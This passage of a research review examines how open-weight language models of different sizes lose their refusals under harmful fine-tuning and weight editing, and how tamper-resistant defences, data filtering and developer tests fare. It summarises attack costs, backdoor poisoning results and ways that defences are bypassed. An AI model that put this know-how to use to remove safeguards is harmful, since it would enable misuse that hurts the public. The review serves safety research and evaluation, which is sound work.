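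In their other experiment, the name was meant to make the models produce useless output on any task. This time the 11B model was the most robust. Its average score fell by 25.0 points when the name appeared, compared with 36.9 for the 770M model. If larger models learned everything faster, they should have been easier to poison in both experiments. The effect of size may therefore depend on what the examples teach, and large models may adopt a meaningful association more readily than a nonsensical response. The difference could also be due to chance, since the experiments covered only three sizes from one series and included no statistical test. Bowen and colleagues cite these weaknesses as their reason for studying many more models.

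Other research on sample efficiency is also inconclusive. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer trained parameters to learn from a given dataset of mathematics problems, which fits the idea that they learn more easily in general. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 harmful documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in both a 600M and a 13B model, so the larger model did not need fewer. But that experiment concerns pretraining, and the 13B model also saw over 20 times as much other text.

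### One set of settings for every size

Identical settings allow a fair comparison only if they suit every size about equally well. The most obvious concern is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a search for the best rate on four harmless business datasets, using nine Qwen3 and Llama models from 0.6B to 32B. With LoRA, the best rate was the same at every size, so using one rate throughout is not unfair in itself, at least up to 32B.

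Model size does matter when the learning rate is not the best one. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the best rate, training became unstable, mostly in the larger models. If Bowen and colleagues used too high a rate, it would have held back their largest models and hidden part of the trend. With too low a rate, all the models would have stopped before learning all they could from the data, and the scores would reflect how quickly each size learns more than how compliant it can become. An attacker can adjust the settings to the model, as researchers did for two large models in 2026, so a comparison at fixed settings does not show the most that training could achieve at each size.

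At a fixed LoRA rank, the share of parameters being trained falls as models get wider, although Bowen and colleagues write that it stays roughly constant. This strengthens their result, because the larger models learned more harmful behaviour even though training changed a smaller fraction of their parameters. The result is also the broadest evidence so far that a low-rank update remains effective as models approach 70B.

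The team did not test full fine-tuning, but expected similar results. Measurements by O'Neill and colleagues support that expectation for ordinary tasks. LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning did, and the gap was smaller at 32B than at 0.6B.

Mixture-of-experts models raise the further question of which parameter count to use as N. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned three such models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, and compared their losses with those of dense models. The best match was a dense model of size

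√(total parameters × active parameters).

For a model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active, this rule gives a dense equivalent of about 10 billion. Kimi K3 would count as a dense model of about 540 billion parameters, more than seven times the size of the largest model in the regression. Even if harmful fine-tuning follows the same rule, the data don't show that the trend continues to that size.

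## Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B under tuned attacks, and the defences tried (2026)

Bowen and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, but an attacker can try many settings and keep the best result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most effective settings for each model separately. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. They then ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B.

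### A separate search for each model

The team attacked each model in nine ways. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data, two were fine-tuning on harmless data, and one changed the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing any weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a program ran 40 trials with different settings, using the results so far to choose what to try next. After every trial, the team measured the StrongREJECT score S and the accuracy M on 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The reported result is

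the highest S among trials with M ≥ 0.9 × M₀,

where M₀ is the accuracy before the attack. A model that starts at 0.45 must therefore still score at least 0.405.

The search makes comparisons across sizes fairer because each model faces settings that suit it. The accuracy limit stops the search from favouring settings that damage the model's general abilities. Without the limit, the highest-scoring full fine-tuning run on Qwen3 8B cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for other skills. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following each also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Accuracy on 560 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, and for a model that starts at 45% the limit is only 4.5 points lower, so some trials will pass or fail by luck.

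### What the smaller models showed

All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. The undefended 7B and 8B models scored 0.86 to 0.90. LoRA averaged 0.81, nearly the same as full fine-tuning at 0.82.

The smallest models scored lower but refused only slightly more often. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.76 and refused 12% of the prompts, while the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.84 and refused 10%. The chat versions of Llama 3 at 1B and 8B also refused 12% and 10%, respectively. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether larger models scored higher because they refused less or because they answered better, but up to 8B, these figures point mostly to better answers.

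The developer's training also affects how harmful a model ends up. Qwen3's chat models generally ended up less harmful than its base models, while Llama's chat models ended up more harmful than its base models.

### The results at 32B and 70B

Hossain and colleagues used harmful LoRA on both larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. On Qwen3 32B only, they also tried jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request comes with a particular jailbreak.

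| Attack | Model family | StrongREJECT at 8B | StrongREJECT at larger size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) | +0.10 |
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) | +0.05 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32B) | −0.01 |

The table is good evidence that size does not protect large models. Llama 3 70B ended close to the maximum score of 1, even though the search for good settings had fewer trials than in the main experiment. The table is much weaker evidence that large models are more vulnerable than smaller ones. Both LoRA differences go in that direction, but the jailbreak-tuning result does not, and the comparison includes only two large models.

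Each figure is also the best result of a single search. The highest of many noisy results tends to be too high, and the bias grows with the number of trials. If the scores of n independent trials followed a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum would be

μ + 2.04σ for n = 30 and μ + 2.16σ for n = 40.

The larger models had 30 trials each, against 40 in the main experiment. If σ were 0.1, the disadvantage would be about 0.01, too little to matter. The trials are not independent, because the program uses the results of earlier ones, but the adjustment is probably still small. There is more uncertainty about how much the best score would change if the team repeated the whole search. Without repeated searches, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and even a gap of 0.10 might be.

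The comparison is also uncertain because the larger models trained on a different and much smaller set of harmful examples than the models in the main experiment. Hossain and colleagues do not state whether the 8B figures in this comparison come from the same reduced set-up, or whether the 10% limit on lost accuracy applied to the larger models. If the 8B models had the larger training set, the comparison probably understates the effect of size, since more harmful data raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70 in a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. If the accuracy limit did not apply to the larger models, the comparison would tend to overstate the effect of size, because the search could have kept a damaged model with a high score.

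The scores also depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues graded the answers in the main experiment twice, first with a large language model and then with a smaller model trained for grading. Llama 3 8B's average score under malicious attacks was 0.85 with the first judge and 0.76 with the second. That difference is almost as large as the one between Llama 3 8B and 70B, so comparing the two sizes is valid only if both had the same judge.

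Refusals score 0, so the 70B model's score of 0.93 means it refused at most 7% of the prompts. The 8B model refused 10% on average after malicious attacks, so it would have scored 0.90 even with perfect answers to the rest. Better answers alone would therefore not quite explain the 70B model's score, and it probably also refused slightly less often. The difference in refusals may be only a few percentage points, which chance or the set-up could produce.

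### Training a model to resist later training

Ordinary refusal training considers only how the released model behaves. Tamper-resistant training also considers how the model would behave after an attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences of this general kind. Many of them simulate an attack during training and minimise a loss of the form

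loss = L(θ) + λR(θ′),

where θ stands for the current weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L is low when the current model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. R is a penalty for whatever the developer does not want to see after an attack, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and heavily penalises the model if it then prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. Booster simulates a single step and penalises that step's progress towards harmful answers. Both aim to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.

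Other defences allow harmful fine-tuning but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP simulates a harmful step and trains the resulting model to fail on ordinary conversation. SEAM, which needs no simulated attack, trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposite directions. A step towards better harmful answers then makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

CRL (contrastive representation learning) instead pushes the model's internal representations of harmful prompts close together, so that the model cannot tell the prompts apart well enough to give detailed answers. Its developers designed it mainly to defend against attacks through prompts and internal representations, which may explain why it did little against fine-tuning in the tests below.

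### How the defended 7B and 8B models fared

Hossain and colleagues first tested five defended versions of Llama 3 8B published by the defences' developers. CRL lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.87. TAR lowered it to 0.76 and made refusals harder to remove. The attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and roughly 0.10 for guessing. Part of the drop came from answer format, since 22% of the TAR model's responses did not name a letter as the question required. When a language model graded the answers by their content, accuracy rose to 0.24, still only about half the undefended model's score. TAR's developers had reported a smaller loss on the easier MMLU,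 from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The loss of capability affects honest users as well as attackers. It also makes the worst-case scores harder to compare, because the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting accuracy. An attacker who starts from the TAR model can end up with an accuracy of about 0.16 and still be within the limit, though that accuracy would count as severe damage in an undefended model.

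The team then applied seven defences to three 8B models, using the settings their developers recommended. Booster, CRL and two others left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B but had no effect on the other two models. Two more defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 0.10, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. Plain fine-tuning on the same data also produced at least one of these drops in accuracy, so the defence was not the cause in that case.

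Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four models of 7B and 8B parameters by letting the attack run for longer. In all 72 runs against defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

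In some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful, so the attacker did not always gain a useful model. CTRAP and similar defences are meant to cause this loss. Another defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr 7B throughout the attack. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr averaged only 0.425 accuracy on general tests, against 0.664 without the defence, and VAA failed to keep harmfulness low on Qwen3 8B. Each run used a single random seed, so the consistent pattern across 72 runs is more reliable than any one result.

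Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that a developer has to finalise the defence before release, and can prepare it only for attacks of limited length, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. An earlier group had shown that some defences are fragile even without longer attacks. They overturned published results for TAR and one other method by changing the random seed or details of the training software.

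### Attacks that need no training

Some attacks don't use fine-tuning, so a defence against fine-tuning may not stop them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two such attacks on models defended with TAR and SEAM. One was direct weight editing, which Volkov had used on undefended Llama 3 models in 2024. Attack success rates rose from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

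TAR resisted weight editing better than SEAM. On one set of harmful prompts, editing raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM. On another set, Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for TAR, from what they describe as the same search. SEAM's rate on that set was 93%, so TAR did better in either case, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

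This is one of the few experiments that test the same defence at several sizes.

| Attack success rate after weight editing | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 68% | 59% | 85% |
| SEAM | 38% | 41% | 73% |
| TAR | 16% | 22% | 26% |

Both defences protected the 8B model less well than the 1B model. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because a prompt counted as a success if any version of the attack worked, and Kuo and colleagues tried more versions on models with more layers. Even so, the table gives no evidence that these defences work better on larger models.

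The team also added simulated weight editing to the defences' training, which reduced attack success rates by 10–20%, but this again prepares for one known attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that defences designed for one stage of a model's life rarely work against attacks at another.

### A limit on slowing the attacker down

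A defence could also try to slow all further training, whatever the data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, called SpecDef. It changes the weights in a way that preserves the model's answers but increases the curvature of the loss. Training then needs smaller steps to remain stable, and therefore more of them. SpecDef slowed training in theory and in experiments, as long as nobody tried to get around it.

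Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to a broad class of such methods, including their own. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training while increasing the model's size only linearly. They conclude that future defences against determined attackers must do something other than control the speed of training. SpecDef could still stop people from accidentally weakening refusals through harmless fine-tuning.

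### What defences still achieve

Full-strength attacks may be the wrong test for some of these defences, because several were designed for providers who let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where harmful examples are a small part of the data. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weaker attack, with short training and mostly harmless data, and also tuned the defences' settings. In this test, Booster reduced the score of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced that of Llama 3 8B from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, all three models scored at least 0.82 with either defence.

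A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define a successful defence, framed the problem in terms of the attacker's training budget. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues similarly write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so in practice defenders can only hope to make this onerous.

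By that standard, the defences have achieved little so far. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have withstood only several hundred training steps when other groups tested them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this estimate.

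A defence that slows an attacker adds more cost on a larger model, because each extra training step takes more computation, but the starting cost is low. Volkov's run on Llama 3 70B cost less than $2.50. A defence that forced an attacker to train ten times as long would raise that to under $25, and would raise the cost for the 8B model from under $0.50 to under $5. To add even $1,000 at 70B, a defence would have to lengthen the training about 400-fold.

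### Filtering the pretraining data

A different strategy is to remove dangerous text from the pretraining data. An attacker can remove the model's refusals just as easily, but the resulting model lacks the knowledge to give certain dangerous answers.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without filtering. They removed documents related to biological threats using a keyword list and, in one version, a small classifier that checked the flagged documents. The stricter version removed 8–9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

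The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. The team measured dangerous expertise indirectly, with multiple-choice questions, and the models had no chat training, so the experiment does not directly test what a chat model would tell a user.

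O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or $68 at $2 per GPU-hour. They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. Their attack data came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to obtain. At 70B, computation would cost roughly ten times as much per token, but the data expense would not grow, because the attacker would need the same kind of documents.

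It is unknown whether a larger model would need as many of those documents. If larger models learn more from each example, a filtered 70B model might need less data than a 6.9B model to recover the missing knowledge, and it might also learn more from the few dangerous documents that the filter misses. Casper and colleagues list the second possibility as an open question, and O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of size to later work.

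Filtering the training data did not reliably protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. The models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They argue that scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas a model needs no rare facts to be rude or attempt a harmful task. This suggests that filtering could limit what a modified 70B model knows about a narrow field, but would not stop it from complying with requests for harassment or propaganda.

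The filtered models also did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A post-training defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this at first. All the defences failed when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since cast doubt on the main result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they found that the filtered model's slower relearning depends on the numerical form of the weights. Rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form, which leaves its answers unchanged, can erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one. Their training runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so they show that the filtered model can begin to relearn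 quickly, but not that it eventually recovers everything it missed.

### The sizes at which researchers tested defences

| Defence | Sizes tested under attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 1B–8B | Hossain and colleagues; Kuo and colleagues |
| SEAM | 1B–8B | Kuo and colleagues |
| Booster | 7B–8B | Hossain and colleagues; Zloczower and colleagues |
| CTRAP | 7B–8B | Zloczower and colleagues |
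| CRL | 8B | Hossain and colleagues |
| SpecDef | 8B | Rosati and colleagues |
| Pretraining data filtering | 6.9B | O'Brien and colleagues |

None of these tests involved a defended model of 70B or more. Rosati and colleagues also applied SpecDef to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but only to time the change to the weights, which took under 15 seconds.

The closest result for a larger model comes from the gpt-oss family, which includes a version with about 120 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in this family, but they do not give the model's size. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, though developers rarely publish how much data they removed. This single result therefore cannot show whether filtering works less well on large models or whether this filter was too weak.

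Cost may be one reason most tests stop at 8B parameters. *CTRAP* (2025) reports that its defence takes about 2.8 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needs more memory. Full fine-tuning of a 70B model already takes about 840 GB of memory, so a defence that updates every weight is expensive for a university group, though it would be a small one-time expense for a company that has just pretrained such a model.

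*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some newer approaches, which seek mathematical guarantees, have also not been demonstrated on the most capable models. A more immediate test would be to apply TAR to Llama 3 8B and 70B, attack both with equally thorough searches, and compare each with its undefended version. This would show whether the protection and the accompanying loss of capability change with model size.

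## Llama 3 from 1B to 405B: what removal exposes, and what developers test

How dangerous a model is without refusals depends on what it knows. A 1B model may answer every question about a weapon but get most of the details wrong, while a 405B model that answers as many is more likely to be right. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately in five Llama 3 chat models from 1B to 405B and five Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 72B. The team works at FAR.AI, as did most of the researchers behind the comparison of 24 models.

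### Compliance times accuracy

The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore multiply two simpler measurements:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended questions that the model answers instead of refusing. A language model wrote the 1,111 questions, which are about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The StrongREJECT grader judged the answers.

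The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on the same three fields. The questions are harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer them probably also has hazardous knowledge. The program compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy therefore does not depend on whether the model would have refused to reply.

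The safety gap is a model's effective dangerous capability after someone removes its refusals, minus its capability before. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 60% and complies with 5% of dangerous questions before removal and 90% after. Its effective capability rises from 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 to 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54, a gap of 0.51. A larger model with the same compliance rates but an accuracy of 80% goes from 0.04 to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. The extra 0.17 comes entirely from the larger model's greater knowledge.

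### Results for Llama 3

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by LoRA fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by editing the weights directly, a training-free method that Volkov also tested. The table shows the results for biology. The last three columns are for the fine-tuned models and give the published accuracy multiplied by the published compliance.

| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after weight editing | Capability before | Capability after | Gap |
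|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | not available | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the change in compliance as a rise from typically under 5% to as much as 95%, though some edited models came closer to 100%. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point under either method. Meta's refusal training had evidently left the knowledge in place at every model size, so removing the refusals restored access to all of it.

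The 405B result extends the evidence on low-rank updates to a model almost six times the size of Llama 3 70B. The same 51 examples raised its compliance from 3% to 80%, about as high as the 70B model's. Lermen and colleagues had left open whether larger models need more harmful data to stop refusing. There is no sign that they do, at least between 8B and 405B, though the team adjusted the training settings for each model.

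Harmless data also removed refusals. After training on 1,000 safe examples, some of them polite refusals of harmful requests, the 405B model complied with 77% of the biology questions, the 8B model with 86% and the 1B model with 26%. A company that adapts a large open model to its own product could therefore unintentionally publish a version that rarely refuses.

### How much of the growth is knowledge

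The wider gap at 405B does not come from weaker refusals in the released model, which complied with 3% of the questions, compared with 2% at 1B. It comes from what the models can do afterwards. Capability after fine-tuning doubled from 1B to 405B, and the increase splits into two factors:

(0.85 / 0.57) × (0.80 / 0.58) = 1.49 × 1.38 ≈ 2.06.

The first factor is accuracy and the second is compliance, so knowledge accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth. Its real share is probably larger, because accuracy rises from 43% at 1B to 80% at 405B, a factor of 1.87, after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing and rescaling.

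Compliance may rise with model size because fine-tuning removes refusals less completely from the smallest models, or because their muddled answers sometimes fail to count as compliance. The biology set has 283 questions, which gives each rate a margin of error of up to six points. The difference between 58% at 1B and 80% at 405B is therefore real, but the difference between 78% at 70B and 80% at 405B is within the margin of error. Weight editing gives a cleaner comparison for the larger models because it left the 8B and 70B models complying with 98% and 99% of the questions. Almost all of the increase in capability between those two models, from 0.73 to 0.81, was therefore due to knowledge.

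The gap also widens with model size in Qwen2.5, but largely because the larger unmodified models refuse much more often. Their biology compliance fell from 74% at 0.5B to 43% at 7B and 21% at 72B. Between 7B and 72B, the gap after harmful fine-tuning grew from 0.41 to 0.60. Roughly four-fifths of that growth came from the larger model being safer before the attack, and the rest from its being more capable afterwards. At 0.5B the gap was negative, because fine-tuning made the model comply less often.

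A safety gap therefore measures how misleading a test of the released model would be. It is a poor measure of danger, because a developer could narrow it by releasing a model that refuses nothing. Capability after removal is a better measure, and it rises with size in both families, though it levels off at around 32B in Qwen2.5.

### Mixed versions at 70B

Meta released the five Llama models at different times, as parts of Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and may have changed the training in between. A difference between the 8B and 70B models could therefore come from the version rather than the size. The obvious irregularity is at 70B, where the unmodified model complied with 18% of the biology questions. This made the gap between the unmodified and modified models smaller at 70B than at 8B. The gap was also smaller at 70B with weight editing.

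Mixing versions does not explain the dip at 70B. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which complied even more often before fine-tuning, at 39%. Using only Llama 3.1 models would have produced gaps of 0.53 at 8B, 0.34 at 70B and 0.65 at 405B, a less regular pattern than the published one. Volkov also found the original Llama 3 70B more willing than the 8B model. Across three versions, Meta seems to have trained its 70B models to refuse less, or trained them less successfully. The choice of version hardly affects capability after fine-tuning, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.64.

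### What happened to the 405B model

Dombrowski and colleagues had eight 80 GB GPUs, too few to hold the 405B model at 16 bits, so they had to quantize it to 8 bits and train it with separate software in a somewhat different set-up. Quantization probably reduced accuracy only slightly, since the model still scored highest on all three parts of WMDP. But any unusual result at 405B could be due to the different set-up or to the model's size.

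The team failed to produce a good edited version of the 405B model, so the weight-editing comparison ends at 70B. Editing was more thorough than fine-tuning for every smaller Llama model. If it had worked at 405B as it did at 70B, compliance would have been close to 100% and capability about 0.84, well above the 0.68 from fine-tuning.

### Lower answer quality

Fine-tuning made the models' ordinary answers worse. Another language model rated each model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Dombrowski and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered the rating by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. After training on the 51 harmful examples, the rating fell from 80% to 58% at 1B, from 93% to 70% at 8B, from 97% to 84% at 70B and from 97% to 92% at 405B. Weight editing changed the rating by at most two points.

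WMDP accuracy did not reflect this damage. Small fine-tuned models lost more of their usefulness than large ones, so multiplying compliance by accuracy probably understates the effect of size on fine-tuned models. An attacker could avoid most of the loss at any size up to 70B by editing the weights instead of fine-tuning.

### Can two scores be multiplied?

The product equals the share of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly only under two assumptions. One is that compliance and knowledge are independent, so that the model is no more likely to refuse the questions it could answer well. If c is the compliance rate and a the accuracy, the true share could lie anywhere between

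c + a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of c and a.

For the fine-tuned 405B model, this gives a range of 0.65 to 0.80, compared with 0.68 from multiplying the published figures. The 1B model's range is much wider, from 0.15 to 0.57. Dependence between the two scores is therefore a serious problem for small models but a minor one for the largest.

The other assumption, that a model does as well on dangerous questions as on the harmless test, is probably false for models of every size. Choosing the right option out of four is easier than writing correct instructions, and a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overstates the danger if models answer dangerous questions less capably than harmless ones. The 405B model's capability of 0.68 does not mean that it gives a competent answer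 to two-thirds of questions about biological weapons. The measure is more useful for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any one model is.

### What Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed

Before removal, the capability score was 0.01 for the 1B model and 0.03 for the 405B model. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would have seen almost no difference between the two models. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the public record by mid-2025 suggested that the leading developers of open models tested only the release version, if they tested at all.

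Meta stated that it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but published neither the methods nor the results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short evaluation in which the model rarely complied with requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. As far as the team knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the refusals before testing. The companies may have run tests they did not publish, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues had asked developers to test for harmful fine-tuning before release.

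### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published such a test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger model as a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, that fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with machine learning expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times the $200 of Lermen and colleagues, and the aim was more ambitious. Wallace's team first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and scores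 on general benchmarks held up. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, giving the biology version access to a web browser.

OpenAI judged the results against its own risk scale, which rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The company had already rated its closed model o3 below High, so it used o3 for comparison.

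In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the rest. It answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Much of the improvement over the released version came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

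Refusal training had hidden part of the model's ability in biology but no measurable ability in hacking. The released model had never refused any of the cybersecurity test tasks. Extra training brought only a slight gain on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. In simulated computer networks, no model completed a task without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time, rather than a lack of specialised skill.

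OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored about as well on most tests. It cited both findings in deciding to publish the weights.

### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

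The test shows what one well-equipped team achieved, so it sets a lower limit on what is possible. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why someone else might get further, including that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might restore knowledge by training the model on documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They doubt that training on those documents would bring quick gains. OpenAI's filter roughly halved several biology datasets before pretraining, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. Casper and colleagues mention this as a case of failed filtering, but the filter was mild compared with removing nearly every document on a topic.

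The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which they did not fine-tune, so the comparison understates what those three models could do. If they still came close, gpt-oss probably added little to what was already available.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, and outside review only partly compensates for that, because the reviewers examined the method while OpenAI did the training and made the decision. The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details and an hour to question the researchers. It reports that they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked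 as most urgent.

### The large open models of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, which published *LoRA Without Regret*, used a similar procedure on a much larger model, Inkling, whose weights it released in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and reports tests on versions with suppressed refusals, intended to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that the company ran a fine-tuning study to draw out worst-case capabilities and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, and two companies for general misuse and harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

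The company also changed the order of release for its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could use and fine-tune the 594-billion-parameter model through the company's service, but that the weights would stay closed until outside testers had finished. The company planned to publish the weights a week later. Until then, it could still withdraw the model or change its safeguards.

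Outsiders working with the released weights produced the published evidence on modified versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.3. Scores for unmodified models are easier to find but nearly useless for judging modified versions. Thinking Machines Lab reports StrongREJECT scores, where higher is safer, of between 98.5% and 99.8% for Inkling and five other large open models. Kimi K2.5 scored 99.5%, yet one tester removed its refusals almost entirely at little cost.

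### Open release and the demand for tests

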